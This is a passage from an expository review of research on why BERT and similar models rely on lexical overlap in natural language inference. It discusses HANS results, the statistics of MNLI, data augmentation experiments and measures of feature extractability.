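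McCoy and colleagues did not report a similar adjustment for BERT. Such an adjustment would probably have needed an extreme cut-off, since Ross and Pavlick found that BERT's confidence was above 99% for nearly all of their affirmative sentences. If researchers set the cut-off using HANS examples, they would also be giving the model information that MNLI training had not provided.

### Natural sentences with high overlap

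Besides differing in their labels, HANS pairs have shorter sentences than ordinary training pairs, and the two sentences in a pair share far more words, as Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov point out in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021). They offer this as an explanation for their own classifier's low accuracy on HANS. That classifier works differently from BERT, but BERT also had to label pairs unlike most of its training pairs.

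In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested whether high overlap causes the same errors in natural sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and selected the MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. BERT was right on 82.5% of the non-entailment pairs in this group and 12.9% of the HANS non-entailment pairs. For the large version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%.

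Joshi and colleagues argue that unfamiliar constructions may account for part of the drop. A non-entailed pair with complete overlap in HANS must contain something that changes the meaning, such as a passive or the word "probably", and these are rare in MNLI. A model might then fail because it has not learned the construction, whether or not it relies on overlap.

The two sets of pairs also differ in that overlap is always complete in HANS, while a hypothesis in the MNLI group may contain a word that is not in the premise. One such word can decide the label. For example, "Two women in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" shares eleven of its twelve words with the same sentence about two men, and the remaining word, "women", is the reason to reject it.

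That example comes from *Looking at the Overlooked*, in which Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar separated complete overlap from high overlap. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, with three seeds each. They then sorted all the pairs in SNLI, the earlier dataset of image captions, by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, and tested the models on them. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

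| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
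| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailment was 83.0% when a few words were new and 13.3% when none were, so its strong preference for entailment is confined to complete overlap. Rajaee and colleagues take this to narrow the scope of HANS, and it does rule out a purely steady increase in BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" as overlap rose towards 100%. But it fits well with the lexical overlap heuristic as McCoy and colleagues defined it, because that heuristic makes no prediction for a pair with even one new word.

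The result also weakens the explanation that BERT failed on HANS because the constructions were unfamiliar. One of the SNLI pairs has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and neither sentence has an unusual structure. The same BERT models scored 29.3% on the HANS non-entailment pairs, which are built from templates, and less than half that on the natural SNLI pairs with complete overlap.

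The exact SNLI figure is uncertain, because crowd workers wrote these pairs and Rajaee and colleagues warn that labels may be wrong more often in rare groups such as this one. If a hypothesis follows from its premise but is labeled "neutral", a model that correctly answers "entailment" is marked wrong. Wrong labels could therefore account for some of the errors, but nearly nine in ten labels in the group would have to be wrong to account for all of them.

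At the other end of the table, where fewer than a fifth of the words were shared but at least one was, BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailment pairs. Rajaee and colleagues call this preference for non-entailment the reverse bias. It extends over a wider range of overlap than the preference for entailment does, and HANS cannot detect it because every HANS pair has complete overlap.

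Low overlap may not be the only cause, because entailment pairs with few shared words also tend to be harder. To see that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", a model has to know that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Joshi and colleagues trained the large RoBERTa on high-overlap pairs only, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on entailment pairs with low overlap. But Naik and colleagues had lowered the overlap of existing pairs by adding a phrase that did not affect the label, and their models answered "neutral" more often. Difficulty and a direct effect of low overlap probably both contribute.

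### How closely BERT follows the heuristics

A model that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would score 0% on all fifteen non-entailment subcases. BERT scored at or near 0% on some of them, but it rejected half of the hypotheses taken from clauses that follow conditional words. The heuristic therefore cannot fully describe how BERT chose its labels.

BERT also cannot have been following only one of the narrower heuristics, because it accepted practically every subject-object swap, and neither of them applies to those sentences. On the swaps it behaved as if it followed the lexical overlap heuristic, but it did not do so consistently on other kinds of sentences.

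The exceptions do not follow the nesting of the heuristics either. BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs (4%) than on the constituent pairs (16%), although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the constructions they chose for the subsequence section may be harder, or that BERT may have adopted a general heuristic and learned exceptions for some of the cases it covers. Joshi and colleagues see the large differences between subcases as a sign that scores on such test sets do not reliably measure reliance on overlap, since they depend on which constructions the designers included. This is a good reason not to treat BERT's 12% as a precise measurement, since the same model would have scored higher on a test set with more conditional clauses and fewer swaps.

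Ross and Pavlick found direct evidence that BERT takes more than overlap into account. They replaced the main verbs of their sentences with other verbs and compared BERT's predictions with its usual predictions for the new verb. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For verbs like "know" and "realize", the divergence was 0.01 before a "that" clause, where such verbs belong, and 0.48 before "to". BERT's predictions thus depended on both the verb and the grammar around it, which the constituent heuristic, taken literally, would ignore.

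HANS scores also describe groups of pairs and cannot show what led to any single answer. When BERT correctly answers "non-entailment", the overlap might have had no effect, or it might have counted towards "entailment" but been outweighed by other evidence. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried to trace individual answers back to the training data. An influence function estimates how much a model's confidence in an answer would change if the model were trained without a particular pair. To keep the computation manageable, they fine-tuned only BERT's last four layers and its classifier, on 10,000 MNLI pairs. They checked the estimates by retraining the model without the tenth of the training pairs that most supported an answer. Its confidence in that answer fell by about 12 points on average,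 while removing a random tenth made almost no difference.

Han and colleagues examined 30 HANS pairs, one from each subcase, and found that the training pairs with the most influence for or against BERT's answer tended to have high lexical overlap. They measured this tendency by fitting a quadratic curve to influence and overlap, with a larger coefficient meaning a stronger tendency. The coefficient averaged 0.00328 when BERT answered "entailment" and 0.00330 when it answered "non-entailment", compared with 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. High-overlap training pairs therefore influenced both answers on HANS about equally.

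This fits a model in which overlap always counts toward entailment and other evidence sometimes outweighs it, but it does not prove that BERT works this way. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap resemble it more than other training pairs do, and they might influence the answer even if BERT used a better rule. Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model exploits a feature.

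Models are right to make some use of overlap. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis removes the entailment. Overlap thus has a high probability of necessity for entailment, so a good model should be sensitive to it but should not treat it as sufficient.

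The best-supported form of the 2019 claim is that complete overlap was usually enough to make the BERT model tested by McCoy and colleagues answer "entailment", with exceptions for some words and constructions. Subject-object swap is the clearest evidence because it uses plain sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, so the errors can't be explained by a rare construction that BERT might never have learned. But accuracy on this subcase ranged from 0% to 66% when McCoy and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with other seeds, so it is also the subcase where generalizing from a single model requires the most care.

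## How the training data rewards going by overlap

In MNLI, complete overlap is good statistical evidence of entailment. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for those that meet each heuristic's condition. They then counted the pairs labeled "entailment", which support the heuristic, and the pairs with either of the other two labels, which contradict it.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share labelled entailment |
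|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because the conditions are nested, each count includes the one below it. Subtracting gives three groups with no pair in common.

| Form of the hypothesis | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the premise, reordered or with gaps | 884 | 189 | 82% |
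| Unbroken stretch, but not a constituent | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Overlap is a weaker sign of entailment when words are reordered, as in HANS's subject-object swaps, or skipped, but even then it correctly predicts entailment more than 80% of the time.

The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the training set, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

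In 133 of the exceptions, about half, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right without learning grammar. It can learn that an unmatched negation means contradiction and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. Dasgupta and colleagues found that such a rule would also work in SNLI, where only 7.5% of the pairs with a negation were entailments among the 10,000 pairs with the highest overlap.

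That leaves 128 pairs, or 0.03% of the training set. In one, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In another, the premise is about Enron executives who were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis stops at "free to exercise".

### What the counts do to the loss

Suppose a model must assign the same probability of entailment to every pair with complete overlap (with neutral and contradiction merged). The loss is lowest when this probability equals the share of such pairs that are entailments, 2,158 / 2,419 = 0.892. At that value, each entailment pushes the entailment score up with a strength of 1 − 0.892 = 0.108, and each non-entailment pushes it down with a strength of 0.892. A non-entailment therefore has about eight times the effect of an entailment, but there are about eight times as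 many entailments, so the effects cancel.

The average loss on these pairs is then

−0.892 ln 0.892 − 0.108 ln 0.108 ≈ 0.34.

A model that ignored overlap and gave entailment a probability of one third, its overall share, would have an average loss of 1.02 on the same pairs. Going by overlap alone therefore removes two thirds of that loss. Learning the grammar could remove the remaining 0.34, but only on these 2,419 pairs, so the average loss over the whole training set would fall by about 0.002.

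The exceptions also appear only about once every 47 updates, with 32 pairs in a batch, and most of the updates in between include no pairs with complete overlap. BERT, with 110 million weights, could even memorise the exceptions one by one, which would lower the training loss as much as learning the rule behind them.

### Why writers produce so few exceptions

The way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses probably explains the pattern. To write a sentence that must be true, a worker can copy the premise and leave something out, as in "She turned to him". A neutral sentence has to say something the premise leaves open, which usually takes a new word. A worker can write a contradiction by adding "not" or by describing a different event, and both bring in new words. In one SNLI contradiction that Dasgupta and colleagues quote, the premise describes several people trying to climb a ladder in a tree,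 and the hypothesis describes people watching a ball game.

McCoy and colleagues note that MNLI draws on many genres, so the scarcity of exceptions to the heuristics is unlikely to come from any one kind of text. They conjecture that every NLI dataset crowdsourced in this way will encourage models to learn the heuristics.

Partial overlap also helps to predict the label, and it affects far more than 2,419 pairs. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured overlap in MNLI by the Jaccard index, the number of different words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in both together. It averaged 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the rest. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov trained a classifier on MNLI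 pairs after masking every word that did not occur in both sentences. It still labeled 56.3% of development pairs correctly, whereas guessing among the three labels would give about a third. Some of this accuracy may come from the shared words themselves, and perhaps from the number of masks, rather than from the amount of overlap.

Partial overlap may even be enough to teach the heuristic. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee and colleagues first tested BERT on NLI without fine-tuning, by having it fill a blank between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It scored 57.5% on the HANS entailment pairs and 53.1% on the non-entailment pairs. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. A random sample of 32 MNLI pairs would probably contain no pair with complete overlap, so BERT seems to have generalized from pairs with less overlap.

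The untrained model's even scores suggest that the preference for entailment arises in fine-tuning. They do not show that the untrained model had a better rule, since it got only 42% of ordinary MNLI pairs right.

The same experiment suggests that label counts are not the only cause. Rajaee and colleagues also drew small training sets in which each level of overlap had equal numbers of each label. BERT was still biased toward entailment on HANS, though usually less strongly. With the largest of these sets (512 examples), it scored 86.8% on entailment and 15.8% on non-entailment, compared with 100% and 0.1% without balancing. The scores varied a lot between seeds, and such small samples may contain other accidental patterns.

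### Adding exceptions to the training data

If the scarcity of exceptions causes the errors, adding exceptions should reduce them. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from the same thirty subcases as HANS, excluding any pair in HANS itself, and retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs. The additions were about 8% of the size of MNLI, but they lowered the share of entailments among pairs with complete overlap from 89% to 53%.

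BERT then scored 100%, after rounding, on all six parts of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, against 84.1% without the additions. ESIM, the recurrent network, also scored at least 99% on every part, so its earlier failure was not due to an inability to represent word order. The bag-of-words model DA reached only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. It did score 100% on the corresponding constituent pairs, where words like "unless" and "probably" are enough to give the answer.

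These results show that the training data were a large part of the problem. However, BERT had seen a thousand examples of each of the thirty templates in the test, so it could have got the same score by memorising the templates rather than learning how grammar affects inference.

### Templates or a rule

To separate these possibilities, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the thirty subcases out of the added pairs and tested the models on those six, so every subcase was left out once. BERT averaged 56% on the fifteen subcases where the hypothesis does not follow, up from 12% after training on MNLI alone. On the fifteen where it does follow, its average fell from 97% to 73%. BERT had largely lost its bias toward "entailment", but it was far from reliable on constructions missing from the added pairs.

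The results behind these averages differ widely. For seven constructions, McCoy and colleagues left out the valid and the invalid inference together, which shows whether BERT could tell them apart. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Construction left out of the added pairs | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 100 | 97 |
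| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 100 | 84 |
| Sentence with "certainly" or "probably" | 96 | 84 |
| Clause joined by "and" or "or" | 100 | 44 |
| Clause under a verb like "remembered" or "said" | 43 | 98 |
| Main clause next to a clause with "although" or "unless" | 97 | 17 |
| Clause after a word like "because" or "unless" | 3 | 100 |

BERT transferred well to prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs. Trained on MNLI alone, it had scored 18% on the invalid inferences with relative clauses. Its score rose from 1% to 93% on the subsequence subcase with a relative clause in the subject, and from 0% to 100% on subject-object swap.

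BERT scored 100% on clauses after words like "unless", but it also rejected 97% of the clauses after words like "because", where the hypothesis does follow. It had switched from accepting nearly all of these clauses to rejecting nearly all of them, so the 100% doesn't show that it learned to distinguish the two types. It also transferred poorly to two of the three garden-path subcases, scoring 10% on NP/S and 7% on MV/RR.

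BERT scored 0% in two tests on passives, but these tests were harsher because the added training pairs were misleading. In one experiment, the added pairs matched passive premises only with valid hypotheses, and BERT then accepted every invalid hypothesis. In another, they matched passive premises only with invalid hypotheses, and BERT rejected every valid one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the second model had learned to answer "non-entailment" to any passive premise. Each model's behavior fitted its own training data perfectly. McCoy and colleagues did not leave out both kinds of passive at once, so the experiments do not show what BERT would have done without this misleading evidence.

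Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this kind of switch with an artificial task. They trained small recurrent networks to classify sequences of ten numbers whose labels depended on an intended feature, such as whether two neighbouring numbers were equal. At first, an easier feature, the presence of the number 2, always accompanied the intended one. They then added between 10 and 100,000 exceptions to the 200,000 training sequences, and trained 1,191 networks in all.

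When the exceptions had the intended feature but no number 2, adding up to about 2,000 of them (1% of the data) only moved the networks from one rule about the number 2 to another. With more, the networks began to use the intended feature. The opposite kind of exception, with a 2 but without the intended feature, corresponds to non-entailment with complete overlap and produced a similar but noisier pattern. When the intended feature was hard to detect, the networks often stopped relying on the number 2 without properly learning the intended feature.

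Exceptions make up 0.07% of MNLI, well below that 1%, while the 15,000 that McCoy and colleagues added come to 3.5%. The threshold may not apply to BERT, because Jha and colleagues used networks without pretraining and found that the number of exceptions needed depended heavily on the feature. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, one exception for every 10,000 ordinary examples was enough. Min and colleagues later improved BERT's HANS scores by adding far fewer sentences than McCoy and colleagues had.

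McCoy and colleagues also tested transfer to the comparison sentences of Dasgupta and colleagues, which are unrelated to the HANS templates. HANS contains no comparisons, and the Dasgupta sentences use different vocabulary and many are implausible. A typical long one compares an arrogant cat with a dog that has glasses and a white dress. BERT accepted all the valid hypotheses before and after the additions to its training data. Its accuracy on the invalid ones rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

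The gain on short sentences is the best evidence that BERT learned something more general than thirty templates. BERT still accepted every valid hypothesis, so the gain cannot come from a new tendency to answer "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues think BERT improved less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) warn more generally in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model trained on a set of difficult examples may still fail on the same phenomenon in sentences of a different syntactic complexity.

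### Whether MNLI's own exceptions matter

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining because they learn more from the few exceptions in MNLI. The same network as BERT, trained on MNLI from random weights, scored 49.9% on HANS, while the pretrained version averaged 62.5% over five seeds.

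Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, while McCoy and colleagues count 261. The difference may come from how each group split text into words, such as how they handled contractions. By either count, these exceptions make up well under 1% of the training set.

To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. HANS accuracy fell steadily. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

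If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, as the description of the results indicates, it comes to about 25,000 pairs, so the great majority had high but incomplete overlap. The 727 pairs alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. This fits the other evidence that BERT also learns from partial overlap.

A related experiment by Tu and colleagues removed far fewer examples. They trained BERT to recognise paraphrases on Quora questions and several other datasets, then tested it on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning. Removing 228 non-paraphrases with identical words, out of about 364,000 training pairs, lowered the PAWS score from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, so a few hundred exceptions can matter, at least in that task.

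BERT scored higher on the parts of HANS that test heuristics with more exceptions in MNLI, its training data. In Tu and colleagues' runs, it averaged 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences. McCoy and colleagues counted 189 exceptions in MNLI that fall only under lexical overlap, 58 that fall under the constituent heuristic and 14 that are subsequences but not constituents. There are only three groups, and they also differ in difficulty, so this pattern is suggestive at most.

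Rajaee and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a two-stage training method from Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. The first stage fine-tunes the model as usual, with three passes through all of MNLI. The second continues training only on "forgettable" pairs, which a weaker model either never learned or learned and then got wrong again. With a bag-of-words classifier as the weaker model, 63,390 pairs were forgettable, and the non-entailment pairs among them had slightly more overlap than the entailment pairs (0.30 against 0.26 on the Jaccard index). The second stage raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%, similar to debiasing methods such as reweighting and confidence regularization. Training on the same number of random pairs instead raised it only to 63.6%.

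Rajaee and colleagues tested whether this gain came from the exceptions among the forgettable pairs. They repeated the second stage after removing either the 782 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap or all 6,350 with at least 80% overlap. The table gives percent accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 29.3 | 48.2 |
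| With a second stage on all forgettable pairs | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Second stage without the 782 pairs | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Second stage without the 6,350 pairs | 51.1 | 60.8 |

They concluded that the benefit does not stem from the exceptions. BERT did keep most of the benefit, losing about 5 of the 27 points it had gained when the 6,350 pairs were removed. But RoBERTa lost 9 of its 21 points, a substantial share.

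The two results are compatible because the models in the two-stage experiment had already been trained on every exception three times in the first stage. Rajaee and colleagues tested whether a model needs the exceptions again to benefit from further training, while Tu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving them out entirely. BERT could have learned from the exceptions in the first stage. The second stage could then have weakened its reliance on overlap by training it on the tens of thousands of other pairs in which overlap no longer favoured entailment. Removing the exceptions from both stages would test this directly, but neither group did so.

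Studies disagree more directly about longer training. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs and found that MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three, while HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap also fell more slowly than the average loss, taking more than 15 epochs to approach zero. This would be expected if rare exceptions take longer to learn.

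But when Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 epochs with 20, BERT's score on the HANS non-entailment pairs rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, less than the variation between seeds, and RoBERTa's stayed at 48.2%. Their BERT models already averaged 63.9% on HANS overall after three epochs, slightly more than Tu and colleagues' did after long training. Longer training may therefore help some set-ups catch up, but not reliably.

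### The cue in newer datasets

Dataset designers now try to remove the link between overlap and entailment, but it is hard to eliminate. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 2,160 pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, and native speakers checked them. Its instructions forbade high overlap between a premise and an entailed hypothesis. Chomphooyod and colleagues then filtered out pairs that a simple word-based classifier or an existing NLI model got right, and had GPT-5.2 write replacements under stricter instructions.

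After filtering, entailed hypotheses still had the highest overlap with their premises, averaging 0.41 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral hypotheses. Chomphooyod and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only overlap to predict the label: entailment when overlap is highest, contradiction when it is intermediate and neutral when it is lowest. They scored the rule with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a label's pairs that the rule finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. The rule scored 57 before filtering and 54 on the normal part of the final dataset, so filtering had barely weakened the overlap cue there. It scored 40 on the hard part, which consists of the rewritten pairs.

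On that hard part, however, a similar rule based only on hypothesis length scored 54, up from 39 on the normal part. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger share of entailment pairs among the rewritten pairs. Because GPT-5.2 wrote these sentences under explicit instructions to avoid overlap, hurried crowd workers cannot be the only source of the cue. A sentence that follows from another has to be about the same people and events, so it is hard to write one without reusing some of the words.

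## Why a model that encodes syntax can still ignore it

Pretrained BERT does well on a task that depends on telling which noun is the subject of a verb, so its errors on subject-object swap probably don't come from an inability to do this. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, hid the verb of a sentence and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. In "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway, have anti-dyspeptic effects", the verb has to agree with "herbs", although the two nouns nearest to it are singular. On about 29,600 Wikipedia sentences with one to four such misleading nouns, the smaller BERT model preferred the correct form 96% to 97% of the time. It was still right 83% of the time on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical type, so it was not just relying on which nouns and verbs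 usually go together.

*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extends this result to more languages and more kinds of agreement, though accuracy falls slightly as the distance between the two words and the number of distracting nouns grow.

McCoy and colleagues point out that they fine-tuned the same version of BERT that Goldberg tested, and that it then scored 0% on subject-object swap.

Agreement is an easier problem than inference, however, because it requires only the number of one noun in one sentence, while a HANS pair requires the model to compare who did what in two sentences. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, cite evidence closer to this task from Tenney and colleagues, who trained probing classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from a model's internal vectors. Using BERT's vectors, the classifiers could identify semantic roles,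 such as whether "lawyer" is the one following or the one being followed, with over 90% accuracy. A model with that information about both sentences has most of what it needs to reject a hypothesis that swaps the roles.

### Two explanations and a test

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) gives two possible explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT doesn't learn some of the necessary syntactic information in pretraining. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT extracts this information but doesn't use it, because few MNLI examples show that it matters for the label. Both hypotheses could be true, for different constructions.

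The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers add a few examples of one construction to the training data. If BERT only lacks the connection between syntax and the inference task, a few examples should be enough, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If BERT lacks the syntactic information itself, it would have to learn each construction from scratch, which would take more examples and help little with other constructions.

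Min and colleagues made their examples by transforming MNLI sentences in two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which they labeled non-entailment. Passivization produces "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", which follows from the original. Combining the two produces "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which does not follow. They paired each new sentence with either the original MNLI premise or the sentence it was made from. The sets had 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs, and the largest was about 0.3% of the size of MNLI.

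They did not check whether the pairs sounded natural (one was "A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. They fine-tuned BERT with five seeds for most sets and 15 for the most successful type of set, and compared the results with the averages of the 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen.

MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout. Pairing each inverted sentence with its untransformed version worked best. On lexical overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, this raised accuracy from 28% to 46% with 101 added pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. With the original MNLI premise instead, 1,215 inversions raised accuracy only to 44%, likely because that premise often lacks some of the hypothesis's words, so these pairs contradict the overlap heuristic less directly. As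 a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences and gave each pair a random label, which produced no reliable gain.

The inversions most resemble HANS's subject-object swaps, but they use different vocabulary and more varied sentences. Accuracy on the swaps rose from 19% to 53% with 101 inversions and to 100% with 405. A general shift towards "non-entailment" could also produce this rise, so the table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on both halves of the other four lexical overlap constructions, before and after adding 1,215 inversions.

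| Construction | Follows: MNLI only | Follows: with inversions | Does not follow: MNLI only | Does not follow: with inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100 | 86 | 41 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 99 | 89 | 33 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 83 | 66 | 45 | 81 |
| Passive | 100 | 67 | 1 | 13 |

After augmentation, BERT answered "non-entailment" more often everywhere, but this general shift was only a small part of the change for prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Before augmentation, it accepted 99% of the valid hypotheses with relative clauses and 67% of the invalid ones. Afterwards, it accepted 89% and 17%. None of the added pairs was built to teach relative clauses, so this is good evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. BERT must already have had information about who did what in such sentences, and a few hundred swaps were enough to make that information affect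 the label.

The evidence is weaker for the other two heuristics. Accuracy on subsequence pairs rose from 5% to 23% when the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, but fell from 99% to 85% when it does. BERT therefore accepted 85% of the valid hypotheses and 77% of the invalid ones, so it hardly distinguished them better than before. Accuracy on the constituent pairs barely changed, which is unsurprising because swapping a subject and object doesn't show how "unless" or "probably" affects whether a hypothesis follows.

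### Why passives stayed difficult

Min and colleagues suggest that passives may be a case of representational inadequacy, in which BERT's pretrained representation is too weak for a small number of added training examples to make the model use it. Even passivized examples did not help. Accuracy on the invalid passives was 1% after training with 1,215 of them, compared with 13% after training with the same number of inversions.

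The results in the table could also mean that BERT partly learned to compare the order of the nouns. After the inversions, it accepted 67% of the valid passive inferences and 87% of the invalid ones, which is worse than if it had treated both kinds alike. The valid inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors" reverses the nouns, just as the added inversions do. The invalid inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" keeps them in order. But noun order can't be all that BERT learned, because it also came to reject the inference from "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" to "The banker called the tourists", where the banker comes before the tourists in both sentences.

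The passivized training pairs also differ from the HANS passives because they pair an active premise with a passive hypothesis, which introduces new words such as "by" and makes the overlap incomplete. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to attend to word order only when it finds such a marker. The poor transfer therefore does not establish that BERT lacks the syntax of passives. BERT succeeded on passives after McCoy and colleagues added thousands of HANS-like pairs to its training data, but this is compatible with BERT having either lacked that syntax before or failed to use it.

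### Extractability and training evidence

The choice between "missing" and "present but unused" may also be too coarse, because a network might represent two features, one much easier to use than the other. Lovering and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning favours a feature more when it is easier to extract from the pretrained representation and when the training data provide more evidence against its rival.

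They consider a task with two binary features. The target feature t always determines the label, while the spurious feature s usually accompanies t but does not determine the label. In HANS, s is complete overlap and t is whatever makes the hypothesis follow from the premise. Training examples with s but not t are the evidence against relying on s, and the s-only rate is their share of the training set. For complete overlap in MNLI, this rate is about 0.07%.

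To measure extractability, Lovering and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the value of a feature for every sentence in a dataset, when the receiver already has the sentences. The sender splits the data into blocks of increasing size and sends the first block at one bit per label. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and so on. If n₁ is the number of labels in the first block,

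MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p is the probability from the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. A label to which the classifier gives 99% costs about 0.01 bits, while one it can only guess costs a whole bit. Two features might both reach 100% accuracy in the end, but the one that the classifier learns from fewer examples will have the lower MDL. Relative extractability is MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

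Lovering and colleagues first used the sequences of ten numbers from the earlier work of Jha and colleagues, in which the spurious feature is the presence of a 2. Sending that feature for 200,000 sequences took about 360 bits. When the target was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training data were exceptions. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, the MDL was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when exceptions were a large part of the training data. (This is more than the 200,000 bits needed without any classifier, because the classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and gave confident wrong predictions.)

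They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target feature was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. Every grammatical training sentence had both features, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The s-only sentences had the singular noun but lacked agreement, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and the s-only rate ranged from 0% to 50%.

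For each model, Lovering and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a pair's relative extractability and the model's test score, averaged over all the s-only rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model always scored higher on pairs with a more extractable target. The correlation was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a recurrent network without this kind of pretraining. The pretrained models usually learned a target that was easier to extract than the spurious feature, even from data in which the two always occurred together, but they needed many examples with the spurious feature alone when the target was much harder to extract.

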